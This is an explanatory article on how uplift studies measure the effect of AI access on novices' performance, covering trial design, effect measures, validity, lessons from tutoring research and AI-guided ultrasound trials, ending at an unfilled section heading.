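# Measuring AI capability by how much it helps novices carry out complex procedures

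## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, relative to a stated alternative. This change is called uplift. Researchers give some participants access to the system and others only ordinary tools such as a web browser, set everyone the same difficult task, and compare how the two groups do. The participants are often novices, meaning people with little or no training in the procedure, though the exact definition varies between studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies. Six of the studies dealt mainly with biology, and the others with fields such as software, cybersecurity and medicine. Seven of the 16 studies examined in some way whether AI could help a person do serious harm.

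Developers used to rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers, because putting questions to a model is quicker than recruiting people. As long as models did worse than human experts in biology, their scores helped to rule out danger. From 2025, the scores could no longer do this. OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a February 2026 essay by Luca Righetti for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that experts scored 44% on the institute's own biology troubleshooting questions, and that the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on a written test of laboratory knowledge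 about pathogens, for which the expert reference score is 31%.

Low scores on written tests had been reassuring, but high scores are much harder to interpret because they leave open whether a beginner could use the model to do the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares this to memorising a driver's manual, which does not necessarily predict how well someone drives. Written tests leave out manual skill and tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. They also leave out the user. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that a benchmark cannot show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model or apply it over a long, complicated task.

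### Four quantities

Discussions of AI capability often confuse four things that researchers can measure separately. The model-alone score is how well the AI system does a task without a novice. Assisted performance is how well a person does with access to the AI system, and independent performance is how well the same person does after losing access. The fourth measure comes from the comparison group and is how well novices do with ordinary tools and no AI at any point. Most uplift studies report the difference between assisted performance and the comparison group's performance.

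*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares novices using AI with novices who had only the internet, with models working alone, and with experts, using eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. On a written test of laboratory knowledge about pathogens, novices with only the internet scored 10.4%, and novices who could also use AI scored 41.3%. The models alone averaged 41.1%, and experts without AI scored 31.0%. Novices using AI matched the models on this test, but not on a molecular biology test, where they scored 25.3% and the models alone scored 49.2%, even though the novices had access to better answers than the ones they gave.

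But on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test drawn from many subjects, the assisted novices in the same study outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. A person using a model can therefore score higher or lower than the model alone. Righetti, writing for METR, says a trial measures the combination of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. A disappointing result may come from a weak model or from users who have not yet learned to work with a strong one, and readers can't tell which from the headline figure.

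Measuring what people can do on their own requires a further test without the AI. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial with 573 consultants on data science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it on three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. When the consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence that the group that had used it did any better. They call the AI an "exoskeleton" because it strengthens people only while they are using it. Judging by ChatGPT's solo score would have underestimated how much it helped on these tasks, and the assisted scores might have been mistaken for evidence that the consultants had gained a new skill.

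### Why chance decides who gets the AI

If people could choose whether to use the AI, those who were keen or technically confident would probably choose it more often, and they might have done better anyway. The same problem arises when everyone has access but some people use the AI more than others. The UK AI Security Institute found in internal studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The extra interaction may have helped, or the more diligent participants may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully at the bench.

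A randomised controlled trial removes this ambiguity by randomly assigning people to a treatment arm, which gets the AI system, or a control arm, which gets the alternative. With enough people, the two arms will be roughly alike in talent, patience and prior knowledge, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Differences in their results then reflect the effect of access plus some chance variation, which statistical methods can put bounds on. For example, Hong and colleagues randomly split 153 novices into arms of 77 and 76 for their 2025 laboratory trial.

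An uplift study can also compare participants with themselves. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten participants without a science background switched between AI and no AI from one task to the next, on a fixed schedule. This design suits a small sample because differences in ability between participants largely cancel out. However, what a participant learned from the AI on one task could help them on a later task without it.

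### Expressing the difference

Researchers report the gap between the arms in several ways, and the same result can look modest or dramatic depending on which they choose. In a hypothetical trial, 10 of 100 people in the control arm succeed, compared with 20 of 100 in the treatment arm. The control arm's success rate, here 10%, is the base rate. In the names below, statisticians use "risk" to mean the probability of any outcome, good or bad.

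| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 20% − 10% | 10 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 20% ÷ 10% | 2 |
| Odds ratio | (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | 2.25 |
| Effect size (d) | (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 0.354 | about 0.28 |

The risk difference is the easiest to picture. A difference of 10 percentage points means that ten more people in every hundred succeed. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of figure for 673 German IT apprentices, whose performance on tasks beyond their formal training rose by 26 to 31 percentage points with AI. The risk ratio omits the base rate, so a ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

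Odds are successes divided by failures, so the odds ratio compares 20 to 80 with 10 to 90. It is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the two differ widely when success is common. For example, a rise from 40% to 80% has a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 6. Readers, and sometimes authors, treat an odds ratio as if it meant "times as likely". Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give for that number is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is still a large effect but closer to three and a half times.

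An effect size suits outcomes scored as points on a scale. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. It is written d, or g after a correction for small samples. If each success in the invented trial is scored as 1 and each failure as 0, the standard deviation is about 0.354, which gives the effect size of 0.28 in the table. Education researchers often use effect sizes because they allow comparisons between tests with different marking schemes.

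### Everyone assigned, or only those who took part

Some participants drop out of trials, and some who have access to an AI system never open it. The standard approach, called intention-to-treat analysis, compares all participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. It estimates the effect of offering the AI and preserves the balance created by randomisation.

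Restricting the comparison to people who followed the rules can upset the balance between the arms. If the weakest members of the control arm drop out, the remaining controls will look stronger than the full arm was, and the AI will look less useful. The restriction can also change whether a result counts as significant, even when the estimated effect hardly changes. On one task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the risk ratio was 1.25 across all 153 participants and 1.28 among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The P-value, which here is the probability of a difference at least this favourable to the AI if the AI had no effect, was 0.059 for everyone and 0.025 for the regular attenders. Many researchers treat 0.05 as the threshold for significance, so only the result for regular attenders would count as significant. It is sounder to read both analyses as showing much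 the same modest advantage, for which the evidence is not strong.

The complier average causal effect is a better estimate of the effect on actual users. Suppose that only half of the treatment arm in the invented trial used the AI, and nobody in the control arm did. If the offer of AI did nothing for those who ignored it, the whole gain of 10 percentage points must come from the half who used it. Dividing 10 by 0.5 gives an effect of 20 percentage points among users. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis and the complier effect as a check on it. They regard the effect of the offer as the right figure for a policy question about wide release, where many people will barely use the tool. A determined user, however, is probably more like the compliers.

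### Four kinds of validity

A trial can be misleading even when its arithmetic is correct. Gipiškis and colleagues classify the ways this happens using a social science scheme that divides validity, the soundness of a conclusion, into four kinds.

Construct validity concerns whether the tasks and scores represent the ability the researchers care about. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the team worried about whether its simulated networks resembled real ones, adding that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift". Internal validity concerns whether access to the AI caused the difference between the arms. The obvious threat is contamination, where control participants use AI they were meant to do without. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

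External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted to learn about lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time costs too much. Statistical conclusion validity is the extent to which the data support a claim that there is an effect, or that there is none. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial had limited power to detect a real difference because few participants completed the individual tasks. The invented trial also has limited power. Although it has 200 participants and the success rate doubled, the usual 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.2 to 19.8 percentage points.

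Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. A flawless experiment gives what Gipiškis and colleagues call "a credible answer to the wrong question" if its task is badly chosen.

### The quarrel over the word

The field has not agreed on what "uplift" means. Gipiškis and colleagues found that four organisations used the word in conflicting ways. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, applied it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK institute, in a 2024 document, tied uplift studies to how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. The AI company Anthropic had a similar focus on weapons but gave no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant improvement from one model version to the next, with no human participants. The word has a separate use in machine learning, where "uplift modelling"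 is a technique for predicting which individuals will respond most to a treatment.

Some critics of the term "uplift" object mainly that it implies a benefit, when AI access may help, do nothing or make people perform worse. They prefer "treatment effect", and they would replace "human uplift study" with a description of the design, outcome, population and comparison. Paskov and colleagues concede that the term is "a misnomer", since some of these studies find no improvement, but they keep it because policy circles have settled on it.

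The objection that "uplift" implies improvement is partly right. On one of the eight task sets in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored 53.4% and novices without it 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The conflict between the safety and productivity senses of the word looks less serious. Gipiškis and colleagues say in their glossary that both communities ask whether AI access increases what people can do, and the UK institute's later report refers to the uplift that systems "provide to users". Defining uplift as a change that may be positive, zero or negative, and always stating what AI access is compared with, answers most of these objections. OpenAI's usage is a separate problem, because a higher score by a model working alone is not a change in what any person can do.

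### Why tutoring research is a useful comparison

Education researchers faced most of these problems long before chatbots existed. For decades they have given some pupils a human tutor or a tutoring program, given others something else, and tried to work out what made the difference. They have had to decide how detailed the help should be, what counts as a fair comparison, and whether pupils can still do the work once the help stops. Research on AI in schools is growing quickly. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) covers 52 studies that can test cause and effect, up from 20 in its March edition. Tutoring studies differ from uplift studies mainly in the outcome they measure. A tutoring study usually measures learning, so pupils take the final test without the tutor, whereas an uplift study usually measures how well people perform with the AI still available. An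 effect size of 0.5 in a tutoring study therefore means that pupils came away knowing more, but the same figure in an uplift study could arise even if nobody had learned anything.

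## Help with answers and help with steps

A tutor can mark a student's answer after the problem is finished, or respond while the student is still working. Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, sorts all tutoring along this line in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, a November 2011 talk about a review he published that year. ITS are intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that follow a student's working. His measure is roughly the number of inferences a student makes between exchanges with the tutor.

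In answer-based tutoring, the student solves the problem on paper, types in the result and learns whether it is right, sometimes with a hint. In step-based tutoring, the student enters each line of the working and gets a response to each. In substep-based tutoring, the student also discusses the reasoning inside a line with the program by typing, such as which law applies. Human tutors can interrupt anywhere, even over a single symbol. In VanLehn's example, a student working out a probability has written "rot" where "not rot" belongs, and the tutor replies, "Almost. Check your 'rot'."

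Answer-level help is help or feedback on the finished answer only, and step-level help is help or feedback on each step towards it. Neither term means that the tutor gives the learner the answer or the step, although the last hint in a series often gives it away.

### One problem, marked two ways

VanLehn, in *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, a later book chapter, sets out a typical physics exercise. A roller coaster at rest 200 metres above the ground rolls down its track with negligible friction, and the student has to find its speed at ground level. With m for mass, h for height, v for speed and g for the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), a correct solution takes about six steps:

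1. Total mechanical energy stays the same, so E₁ (at the top) = E₂ (at the bottom).
2. At the top, all the energy comes from height: E₁ = mgh.
3. At the bottom, all the energy comes from motion: E₂ = ½mv².
4. Therefore mgh = ½mv².
5. The mass cancels, which leaves v = √(2gh).
6. With the numbers put in, v = √(2 × 9.8 × 200), or about 62.6 metres per second.

The solution printed in the chapter goes wrong at step 3, where it omits the ½. This turns the formula at step 5 into √(gh), and the solution ends with a speed of 44.7 metres per second. Even √(9.8 × 200) is only about 44.3, so there also seems to be a small arithmetic or typing error. Suppose a student hands in exactly this working.

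With answer-level help, the student enters 44.7 and learns that it is wrong. The student naturally redoes the arithmetic and finds the small slip, but the corrected answer, 44.3, is also wrong, so the student can't tell that the correction was an improvement. Checking the units doesn't help, because √(gh) also has units of metres per second. The student knows only that at least one of the six steps is wrong, which leaves 63 possible combinations of faulty steps. A general hint, such as a reminder that energy is conserved, sends the student back to a step that was already right.

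With step-level help, the student enters E₂ = mv² and sees at once that the line is wrong. The program has already accepted the two lines before it, so the student has only one short line to search for the mistake. If the student is still stuck, the program can give more specific hints. *When Is Tutorial Dialogue More Effective Than Step-Based Tutoring?* (Chi, Jordan and VanLehn, 2014) gives the hints for a very similar step in Andes, a step-based physics program. A student who keeps asking for help gets a suggestion to work on the definition of kinetic energy, then a question about the object's kinetic energy, then the rule itself, and finally the exact equation to write down.

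Step-level feedback has a weakness too. Andes accepts any true equation, so a student could fill a page with correct equations without getting closer to the answer. Andes has a separate kind of help for students who don't know what to do next.

### What the review found

VanLehn examined why human tutors were thought to be so much more effective than computer tutors. From about 20 studies, he found only weak evidence for the popular explanations, such as detailed diagnosis, sophisticated teaching strategies and motivation. He found strong evidence for hints that move the student's reasoning forward and for quick feedback on errors. Computer tutors also give hints and feedback, so if human tutors were still more effective, the likely reason was that they gave this help on smaller steps of reasoning. VanLehn calls this the interaction granularity hypothesis, and it predicts that students should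 learn more with each reduction in step size.

The results of VanLehn's review differed from what researchers commonly expected. They had expected effect sizes of about 0.3 for answer-based tutoring, 1.0 for step-based tutoring and 2.0 for human tutors, all compared with no tutoring.

| Type of tutoring | Expected d | Average d found | Percentile for the d found | Number of comparisons | Share statistically reliable |
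|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.3 | 0.31 | 62nd | 165 | 40% |
| Step-based | 1.0 | 0.76 | 78th | 28 | 68% |
| Substep-based | — | 0.40 | 66th | 26 | 54% |
| Human | 2.0 | 0.79 | 79th | 10 | 80% |

The percentiles show where the average tutored student would rank among untutored students, if scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The average untutored student is at the 50th percentile. An effect size of 2.0 would put the average tutored student at the 98th percentile, and an effect size of 0.79 would put that student at about the 79th.

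The belief that human tutoring has an effect size of 2.0 comes largely from a 1984 article by the education researcher Benjamin Bloom. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a reference page from an American centre for research on learning, notes that Bloom's tutors held their students to a higher standard of mastery than the comparison classes did. Part of the effect may therefore have come from the stricter standard.

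The averages in the table come from different experiments with different students and different untutored groups, so it is risky to subtract one from another. For example, the average advantage over no tutoring is much smaller for substep-based programs (0.40) than for step-based ones. But in 11 experiments that compared the two directly, the substep-based programs did slightly better, by 0.16 on average, and none of the 11 differences was statistically reliable. The two are probably about equally good, and the 0.40 probably reflects which studies happened to supply it.

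There is little direct evidence that step-based tutoring works better than answer-based tutoring, because VanLehn had only two comparisons of them. Step-based tutoring was ahead by an average of 0.40, close to the gap of 0.45 in the table, but only one of the two results was reliable. Human tutors beat step-based programs by an average of 0.21 in ten direct comparisons, three of them reliable, so they may still have a small advantage. An advantage of 1.0, which the old expectations implied, looks very unlikely.

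### The interaction plateau

VanLehn calls this pattern the interaction plateau. Students learn more with help on answers than with no tutoring, and more still with help on steps, but substep-based programs and human tutors add little beyond that. LearnLab attributes the plateau to good instructors placing the steps close enough together for most students to get from one to the next by themselves. Students who can do that don't need finer help. When help is given only on answers, the gaps are too large for many students to work through.

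LearnLab restricts the claim to tasks with several well-defined steps, and to comparisons in which everyone learns the same content from the same tasks. The second condition is hard to meet. In a 1999 experiment by Reif and Scott, 45 physics students did their homework with human tutors, with a step-based program or in the usual way. Compared with ordinary homework, the effect size was 1.31 for the tutors and 1.01 for the program, and the difference between the two was not reliable. But the tutors and the program both taught a particular method of solving problems, which the other students may never have seen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that step-based programs work about as well as human tutors than that both improve on less detailed help.

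Small samples are another difficulty. In three studies with 26, 21 and 12 participants, researchers added typed dialogue to Andes and compared it with written explanations of the same content. Two found no significant difference, and in the third the dialogue did somewhat worse. Studies this small can easily miss a moderate benefit, so these results are only weak evidence that the two forms of help are equally effective.

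VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) ran seven experiments for *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* Students answered questions such as whether a light car or a heavy truck feels the greater force in a head-on collision, and typed a paragraph explaining why. The researchers had worked out in advance which points a good answer needed, an average of 4.6 per problem. Students who missed a point or got it wrong either discussed it with a human tutor over a typed link, discussed it with one of two dialogue programs, or read a short text covering it. Everyone then studied a model answer.

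When the researchers began in 1999, they expected the human tutors to be the most effective, and they were surprised when all the groups learned the same amount in the first experiment. The students in that experiment had already taken college physics, and the material suited their level. In later experiments, novices who had not taken college physics studied the same material and learned reliably more from dialogue than from less interactive teaching. The effects were large. After the researchers rewrote the material for novices, the advantage of dialogue was no longer reliable.

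So the plateau seems to depend on whether people can follow the written explanation. LearnLab suggests that a human tutor can "translate" advanced material into a novice's terms, which a fixed text can't do. This exception may matter more for uplift studies than the plateau itself, because their participants are often beginners and much of the technical material they can find online is written by specialists for other specialists. If the pattern in college physics holds here, conversation should help most when beginners face material like this.

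Chi and colleagues suspected that dialogue had failed to beat step-level help because tutors, whether human or computer, made poor choices about when to ask a question and when to give the answer. A rule for making these choices is called a tutoring policy. Their dialogue program, Cordillera, covered the same physics as Andes. One version made its choices at random, and another followed a policy that human experts had helped develop. A third used a policy from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm works out from records of earlier students which choices led to the most learning.

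The study's 163 participants solved the same seven problems and took the same test before and afterwards. On the final test, adjusted for starting scores, the 29 students who used the version of Cordillera with the best policy scored 0.64 out of 1, and the 33 who used Andes, which gives step-level help, scored 0.51 (d = 1.13). The other two versions of Cordillera were not significantly better than Andes, even though their conversation was as fine-grained as the best version's and their students spent more than twice as long on the problems as the Andes students.

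That result is striking, but the comparison with Andes was confounded. The researchers recruited the groups in different years instead of assigning students at random. Cordillera also asked conceptual questions during the problems, which Andes did not, and a hidden human helped it by matching students' replies to a list of expected answers. Cordillera students with the best policy trained for an average of 260 minutes, compared with 116 for the Andes students. Chi and colleagues adjusted for training time statistically, and five of their six measures still favoured Cordillera. But the groups' training times overlapped so little that the adjustment depends heavily on assumptions about how much the Andes students would have learned from more practice.

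### When the user chooses the grain

A general chatbot doesn't fit any single one of VanLehn's classes, because the user decides how fine-grained the help will be. Someone working on the roller coaster problem can type in 44.7 and ask whether it is right, paste in all six lines and ask where the mistake is, or talk through what kinetic energy means. They can also ask for the whole solution straight away, whereas even the last hint in Andes gives only the step in question. Two people in the same treatment arm may therefore get very different kinds of help, even though the study will label both as "access to AI".

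This freedom is useful only if people know when they need help and ask for it, and research on human tutoring gives some reason to doubt that they do. VanLehn's chapter describes a study of medical students who could ask their tutors anything over a typed link. They asked only about 3.3 substantial questions an hour over 28 hours of tutoring, and apathy is an unlikely reason because the course mattered so much to them. The rate may be different with chatbots, which people may question more freely. But students may also fail to notice what they don't understand. In another study in the chapter, 85% of weaker students' comments on their own understanding were positive, compared with 54% of stronger students' comments. People won't ask about a gap they haven't noticed, so a chatbot that waits for questions may never find it.

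Step-level help also depends on what information the model receives. Andes receives every equation as the student enters it, but a chatbot receives only what the user chooses to type, paste or photograph. This may not matter much for written work. At a laboratory bench without a camera, the user has to describe a movement, colour or texture in words, and a beginner may leave out the one detail an expert would have asked about. The conversation can look like step-level help when the model is responding only to the user's description of the step, which may be wrong.

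These reasons are enough not to treat VanLehn's effect sizes as forecasts of uplift. Most of them also measure learning on school or college problems rather than assisted performance, and the two can move in opposite directions. VanLehn notes that inexperienced tutors sometimes prompt students too much, which reduces both errors and learning. The reduction in errors would be a success in an uplift study, even though the lost learning would be a failure in a tutoring study. Similarly, a hint that gives away the next equation completes the step even if the student learns nothing from it. If a chatbot can supply a correct finished answer to a written task, the user may not need help with the steps.

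Physics exercises are also unusually tidy, because their designers know every step in advance, can check each one immediately and can test the hints before any student sees them. Someone using a chatbot for a long practical procedure may get unchecked advice and may not discover a mistake until much later. The tutoring results are still a good reason to record what kind of help participants received and at which steps, but researchers can't use them to predict how large the benefit will be.

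### Software that guides the hand

Step-level help can work for manual skills as well as for equations. VanLehn and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which a tutor taught preschool children to build a complicated block structure. The most successful method was to offer less help after each success and take more control after each failure. Demonstrating the whole procedure was less effective.

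Software can do something similar only if it can track the work, which is possible in ultrasound scanning because the image changes with every small movement of the probe. A beginner has to find the right spot on the patient's body and then tilt, turn and slide the probe until the organ appears clearly. In 2020, US regulators authorised Caption Guidance, the first software to give live AI guidance for taking medical images. It suggests probe movements, shows an image-quality meter and records automatically when the picture is good enough.

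In 2021, Narang and colleagues published the main study behind that decision. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound professionals, eight nurses with no experience of ultrasound took a short course and then scanned the hearts of 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber and to check for fluid around the heart, and 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle. The experts were judging whether the images were usable, so the study did not show that nurses could make a diagnosis.

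Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts*, tested similar software for the lungs. At four clinical sites, 176 patients with shortness of breath each had two scans, one by a health worker using the AI and one by an expert without it. For each of the eight zones in the examination, the software shows the health worker where to place the probe and what a good image looks like. It then labels landmarks such as ribs on the live picture, and the quality meter rises or falls as the probe moves. After 60 seconds without a good enough image, the health worker can save the best one so far and move on.

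Five experts, who did not know who had done each scan, rated 98.3% of the health workers' scans as being of diagnostic quality. The difference of 1.7 percentage points from the experts' own scans was not statistically significant. Some of the "nonexperts" in the paper's title were physicians who already had experience of lung ultrasound, and they did 38 of the 176 scans. The other health workers each had a half-hour presentation and 2.5 hours of supervised practice, and Baloescu and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be typical novices.

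In a newer heart study, *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), eight nurses also scanned 240 patients with the help of software, and every examination was good enough for the four main assessments. Of the clips that the software judged good enough and recorded automatically, 99.7% were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% of those the nurses chose to record themselves. The nurses probably recorded by hand mostly when a good view was hard to find, so the gap would overstate the value of the automatic judgement. Even so, recognising a good image seems to be a large part of the skill.

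None of these three studies measured uplift, because none had a group of novices who scanned without AI. Chiu, Lin and colleagues (2023) included such a group in *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment*. They randomly assigned 30 nurses, nurse practitioners and emergency medical technicians with no ultrasound experience to scan with or without AI guidance. Each person scanned one area of the abdomen in ten healthy volunteers. With guidance, 84% of the scans were acceptable, compared with 68% without it. Because most unaided scans were already acceptable, reporting only the 84% would have made the software look far more important than it was.

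In that trial, the risk difference was 16 percentage points and the risk ratio was about 1.24, while the published adjusted odds ratio was 3.82. Guidance added about 14 seconds to each scan, mostly in the first few rounds. The 300 scans came from only 30 people, so they carry less information than 300 independent attempts would.

Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, looked for a more lasting effect. They gave 38 hospital doctors in training a portable ultrasound device for two weeks, randomly assigning them to use it with or without AI guidance, and then tested them on a different make of device. The typical doctor who had trained with guidance took 151 seconds to record five views of the heart, compared with 267 seconds for the other group, and recorded better images. The doctors had used their devices only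 about five times each, so this is fast learning if the result is confirmed. But only 33 doctors finished the trial, all the tests used the same volunteer patient, and the groups had differed at the start in how many views they failed to obtain.

Results can also be much worse outside large hospitals. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026) followed ten beginners in rural and remote Australia who used guidance software from the company behind Narang's study. Among 181 patients, the beginners obtained diagnostic images from beside the breastbone in 72% of cases and from the tip of the heart in 55%. Only 81 patients had a good enough scan from both positions. Wright and colleagues scored the scans differently, so these results are not directly comparable with the 98.8% in Narang's study, but they concluded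 that the method was better suited to occasional use than to routine work.

The odds of a complete scan were 2.86 times as high from a user's eleventh scan onwards as in the first ten, but some of this difference may reflect which people did the most scans rather than practice. Doctors did 110 of the 181 scans, and experience and profession were too closely linked for the researchers to separate them well. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual users, neither experience nor profession had a clear association with image quality.

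## Choosing what the AI is compared with

An uplift study measures the difference between two arms, so its result depends as much on what the AI system is compared with as on the system itself. Tutoring research shows how much this matters, because researchers have tested similar programs against many kinds of teaching. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It combined 107 effect sizes from 14,321 participants and grouped them by what the comparison students had instead of an intelligent tutoring system.

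| What the comparison students had | Average effect size (g) | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Other computer-based instruction | 0.57 | 72nd |
| Teacher-led classes | 0.42 | 66th |
| Textbooks or workbooks | 0.35 | 64th |
| Small-group teaching | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Individual human tutoring | −0.11 | 46th |

The percentiles show where the average tutored student would rank in the comparison group. The results for small groups and human tutors were not significantly different from zero. Depending on the comparison, the effect of the same kind of program can be accurately reported as 0.57 or −0.11, so a seller of tutoring software and a critic could each quote the figure that suits them.

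As with VanLehn's averages, subtracting one of these averages from another can mislead. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier review in which computer-based instruction in general beat traditional classroom teaching by 0.31. Intelligent tutoring systems beat teacher-led classes by 0.42, so subtraction suggests that they should beat other computer-based instruction by only about 0.11. Studies that compared them directly found a difference of 0.57. Researchers who want to know how an AI system compares with a particular alternative therefore have to test it against that alternative.

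Results can differ widely even between studies that describe the comparison in the same way. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found average effects of 0.01 to 0.09 for school mathematics, mostly in comparisons with regular classes. Ma and colleagues found an effect of 0.42 against teacher-led classes, but they covered all subjects and levels of education, which may explain part of the gap. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper also found smaller effects in programs that lasted a school year or longer, and among low achievers. But "regular classroom instruction" can also mean either good or bad teaching. "Internet access" is just as loose a label in an uplift study, where one person may search expertly and another may give up after the first page of results.

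### Matching content and time

To isolate the effect of the help itself, researchers have to give both groups the same content and the same amount of time. If a tutoring program covers a topic that the comparison class leaves out, and the final test includes it, the students with the program will probably do better even if it teaches badly. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper describe a study of an algebra program whose users scored 0.22 standard deviations above students in traditional classes on average, but only 0.02 above them on the statewide test. One possible reason is that the other measures were closer to what the program taught.

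The content of an uplift study includes the instructions, background reading and training that participants receive. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with preliminary advice on uplift studies from people who have run them. They warn that if only the treatment arm gets a lesson in using AI, the lesson may also teach some of the science. Giving the lesson to both arms avoids many such problems. Wiles and colleagues gave consultants both access to ChatGPT and training in using it, so their trial measured the combined effect.

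Time matters because pupils who use a tutoring program have less time for something else. In another study that Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper cite, sixth-grade pupils spent 40% of their class time learning mathematics with tutoring software and the rest in regular lessons. They did slightly worse than pupils who had regular lessons all year, with an effect size of −0.15. The study compared the software with the teaching it replaced. If the pupils had used the same software as extra homework, the result would have included the benefit of extra study and would probably have looked better.

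A recent university trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors may be a larger example of the same problem. Bartanen (2026) discusses it in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course's online platform by 0.90. The researchers who ran the trial suggest that the tutor may have displaced existing learning activities. If so, grades could have fallen even if the tutor's explanations were good.

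Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on the question. A university deciding whether to offer the tutor should count the displaced work, because its students would probably drop the same activities. But the result doesn't show how much students learn from an hour with the tutor compared with an hour of ordinary study. Similarly, in an uplift study, if people with AI spend less of a fixed working day reading papers, that is part of the effect of having AI, but giving them an extra day adds a second treatment.

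### What each comparison can answer

Uplift studies often give the control arm the internet without AI. If the treatment arm has the internet too, this comparison shows what AI adds to the information people can already find for themselves. Otherwise, the study tests AI as a replacement for searching. Some practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues had seen participants who had both rely so heavily on AI that they neglected the web.

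A control group without AI is less realistic than it used to be, because people who can't get one company's model can usually use another's. Comparing against such a group estimates the effect of having AI at all, and may greatly overestimate the effect of releasing one more model. The comparison can still be appropriate for judging risk. If every developer compared its model only with its competitors' models, each could correctly report that it had added little, even if AI as a whole had made a dangerous task much easier.

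Comparing a new model with an older one comes closer to the question a developer faces before a release. It also gives every participant an AI system, so they have less reason to drop out or cheat. However, researchers who only compare each model with its predecessor could miss a large improvement that builds up in small steps. If five successive models each raised novices' success rate by 4 percentage points, a trial of ordinary size would probably miss each step, even though the total rise would be 20 points.

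Comparing AI-assisted novices with the model alone shows whether the novices improve on the model's performance or fall short of it. They may fall short by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers.

When novices and an AI both fail at a task, an attempt by someone more experienced can show whether the task was possible. In Project Fetch, run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, non-expert volunteers and later Claude by itself tried to get a robot to retrieve a beach ball. The hardest part was writing a program that would make the robot do this autonomously. The volunteers who reached that stage failed, and so did Claude, which got the robot behind the ball but controlled it poorly. An Anthropic researcher with more experience of robotics succeeded, which showed that the task could be done with that equipment.

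Comparing novices with trained experts also shows how far the novices still have to go. Novices using AI outscored experts on the written laboratory test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but consultants using AI still fell short of expert data scientists in the trial by Wiles and colleagues. Doubling novices' success rate is more worrying if it brings them to an expert's level than if it takes them from 1% to 2% on a task that experts nearly always complete.

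Experts are a reference point rather than a control arm, because researchers can't randomly assign a beginner to have years of training. Experts and novices also differ in other ways, including age, confidence and interest in the task. The experts need a fair chance to perform well, since a novice with AI can more easily match a specialist who is tired, working outside their own field and paid a flat fee. STREAM therefore calls for model reports to describe how the people who provided the human scores were recruited, how their test differed from the model's, and what time, resources and incentives they had.

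### Keeping AI out of the control arm

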